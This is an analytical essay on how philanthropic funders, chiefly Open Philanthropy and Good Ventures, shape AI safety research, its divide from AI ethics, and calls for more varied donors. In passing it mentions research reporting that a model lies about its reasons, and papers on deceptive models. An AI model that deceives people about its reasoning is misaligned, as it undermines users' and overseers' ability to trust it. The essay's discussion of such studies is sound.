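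They argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at an AI company, building language models at work and reading papers from the same forums in spare time on how to make them safer. Open Philanthropy's own 2023 survey supports part of this account, since a quarter of respondents named a university group as a major influence on their careers. But people who enter a field by the same route can still disagree about what to do in it.

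The money also reached people outside this circle. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to take a term off teaching, treating the money as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. Ahmed sees this as a way for a funder's ideology to spread unnoticed, but it could equally be how a field gains people who don't share the funder's views. Finding out which would require checking whether these professors changed what they studied and whether they reached conclusions the funder disliked.

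Researchers post work on the forums without peer review and quickly build on each other's results because they think the problem is urgent. Useful ideas spread faster this way, but so do errors, especially if most readers share the author's assumptions.

Prizes can draw attention to a funder's questions, but funders have also used them to seek criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about AI. After FTX failed, the fund's former head, Beckstead, wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the prizes would probably never be paid, and advised entrants to save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy. That contest sought arguments that might change Open Philanthropy's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. It drew 135 entries, according to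 Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Asking for such arguments is better than ignoring them, but someone who thinks a funder is asking the wrong questions is unlikely to enter its contest.

Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth rather than compare it closely with others. Other academic fields also have favourite books, close networks and important patrons, so the study can't show that AI safety is unusually insular. It also can't show what the community's members would have studied with different funding. The field has also changed since the team began work in 2022. By 2026, only about 16% of safety papers at leading machine learning conferences had a visible link to the specialist organisations and funders. Ahmed has since interviewed members of the community and was due to present preliminary findings in a talk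 announced by UC Santa Cruz (2025).

### Safety research and ethics research

The field looks very different under a broader definition of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 candidates to 383 papers.

"AI Safety for Everyone" sorts AI safety research into eight groups. The largest deals with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a classifier that learns from wrongly labelled examples. The smallest covers undesirable behaviour, including the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. The paper argues that defining the field by existential risk excludes people who work on other dangers, misleads the public and makes people who doubt that risk resist safety measures.

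The review leaves out the forums and most preprints, nearly the opposite of the gap in Ahmed's study, and its search ended in November 2023. It shows that safety research, broadly defined, is varied, but it does not show that philanthropic funders support that variety.

Many researchers who study bias, privacy and discrimination call their subject AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often these researchers work with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of the selected papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

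The figures imply that about 51% of collaborations would have been within one field if authors had paired up without regard to field. Collaborations between safety and ethics researchers were therefore about a third as common as expected by chance.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers, which makes the connection look fragile. Much of this concentration comes from the network's shape rather than from the divide between the two groups, since the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

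Roytburg and Miller list separate funding, conferences and departments among the things that keep the groups apart, but they did not measure the effect of funding. Training may matter as much. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to place less value on studies with human participants and to collaborate less across disciplines. Respondents said the main obstacles to such studies were lack of time, money and participants. A donor could relieve some of these shortages, but money alone would not persuade technical researchers that interviews are good evidence.

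Most of the survey's participants came through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so the divide may be wider among people who don't attend such events.

### The reputation of effective altruism

Some AI ethics researchers say that concern about future catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from harms that AI already causes. Their examples include hiring software that favours people who resemble past employees, and police arresting the wrong person because of a face recognition error.

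Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. He asked what other views might be heard if donors had backed a wider range of people. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on AI safety, argues that the safety field and the leading AI companies grew out of the same utopian ideas, and that the field therefore helped start the race it now warns about.

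Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics at 12 academic conferences, which doesn't suggest that safety has pushed ethics out. However, two of the conferences specialise in ethics, and the counts can't show how much ethics research there would have been otherwise. The objection is stronger for Congress, where a few staff members may handle AI for an entire office.

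Politico made this case in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico suggested that the fellows could crowd out other concerns and benefit the leading AI companies. Some politicians and officials who oppose AI regulation dislike the same network because they think it will hold those companies back. A link to effective altruism can be enough to make both groups of critics distrust a researcher. Sam Bankman-Fried's prominence in the movement made that distrust easier to spread.

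The usual reply is that people should judge research by its methods, not its funders' philosophy. If a team reports that a model lies about its reasons and publishes the test, someone who despises effective altruism can run the test and check the result.

This reply works best if people repeat the tests. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) found in a pilot study of ten alignment papers that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine openly discussed their limitations. The sample was very small and Navaie assessed it alone, but he calculated that the true share of papers citing such checks was unlikely to exceed 28%. Funders could make the reply more convincing by paying critics to repeat the most influential experiments.

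Readers also can't learn which studies nobody funded by judging the methods of published papers. They could find that ten papers on deceptive models are sound and still not know whether a paper on wrongful arrests would have been more useful.

### Does the donor's name affect how people receive the research?

Leading conferences have accepted 120 safety papers that name Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements. This is little evidence that reviewers don't mind the source of funding, because they normally can't see authors' names or acknowledgements.

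Universities and government agencies have openly accepted philanthropic money. Berkeley hosted a centre, and the National Science Foundation ran a joint programme. Supporters can treat this as a sign of respectability. Ahmed, speaking to Overthink, cited the National Science Foundation's $20 million programme as an example of the community's money flowing through traditional institutions. We can't tell who is right from the partnership alone, because a public body might join out of conviction or for the money.

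Officials have also used donor-funded research. Coefficient Giving reports that national AI safety institutes adopted tests it had funded and that the British government cited Epoch AI's work. These examples come from the donor and leave out any officials who ignored a report because of its funding.

Coefficient Giving itself thinks the source of funding matters in policy work. It says conservative groups benefit from recognisably conservative donors, and groups working on European policy benefit from European donors. This is an experienced funder's judgement and not a measured result, but a researcher could test it by giving officials the same short report with different funders named on the cover and asking how much they trusted its findings.

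### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several causes that Open Philanthropy had supported. These included work on the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, work on whether AI systems could be harmed, and some projects in the rationalist community, a network with close ties to effective altruism and LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, was among the groups that lost support.

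The withdrawals left most technical safety research unaffected, but they showed that a grantee can do good work, keep the confidence of the grantmaking staff who investigated it, and still lose its funding. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund.

When a dominant donor leaves a whole subject, every group working on it needs new funding at once, and the remaining donors must choose between groups that had never competed for their money. Some of these subjects found support elsewhere. Macroscopic Ventures, for example, funds work on whether AI systems can be harmed. But a nonprofit that loses a grant still has salaries to pay this year, and a new grant that arrives two years later can't cover them.

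### Would more funders add variety?

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy argued that new donors could back projects outside Good Ventures' scope, correct its blind spots and give policy groups a broader base of support. It also thought the field as a whole needed more money.

Coefficient Giving estimated that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the AI safety grants that only just met Good Ventures' standard. This is plausible, because a project that Good Ventures avoids for reasons other than cost-effectiveness may be better than the weakest one it funds. But the estimate relies on the judgement of Coefficient Giving, which was trying to attract donors.

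It also compared AI safety with work on climate change, which received roughly $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023. It estimated that this was about 20 times the total for AI safety in 2024. If climate giving has stayed the same, the 2026 estimates for AI safety would lower the ratio to between five and eight. Neither ratio measures how much good another dollar would do.

Some grantees want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their income. Suppose a nonprofit with $2 million from other donors accepts up to the same amount from Good Ventures. If a new donor gives $1 million, Good Ventures can add another $1 million. The nonprofit's budget grows from $4 million to $6 million, but Good Ventures still supplies half.

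New donors may not bring new judgements if they rely on the same adviser. Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety by October 2025. Suppose an unusual but sound proposal has a 30% chance of persuading any one funder. If five funders judge it independently, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will say yes, compared with 30% if all five follow the same adviser.

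Coefficient Giving tailors its recommendations to each donor's interests, so the donors it advises don't all fund the same work. Longview Philanthropy and the Tactical Opportunities Fund also advise donors independently. But many potential donors work at AI companies and know the same researchers and grantmakers, so separate advisers may hear about the same projects and trust the same references.

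New donors who support the same organisations would protect them if Good Ventures withdrew again, but would do little to broaden the research. One possible measure of whether a new donor adds variety is the share of its money that goes to people Coefficient Giving rejected or never considered. To raise that share, a donor could give part of its budget to a university panel that includes ethics researchers and critics of effective altruism, and let the panel choose both the topics and the recipients.
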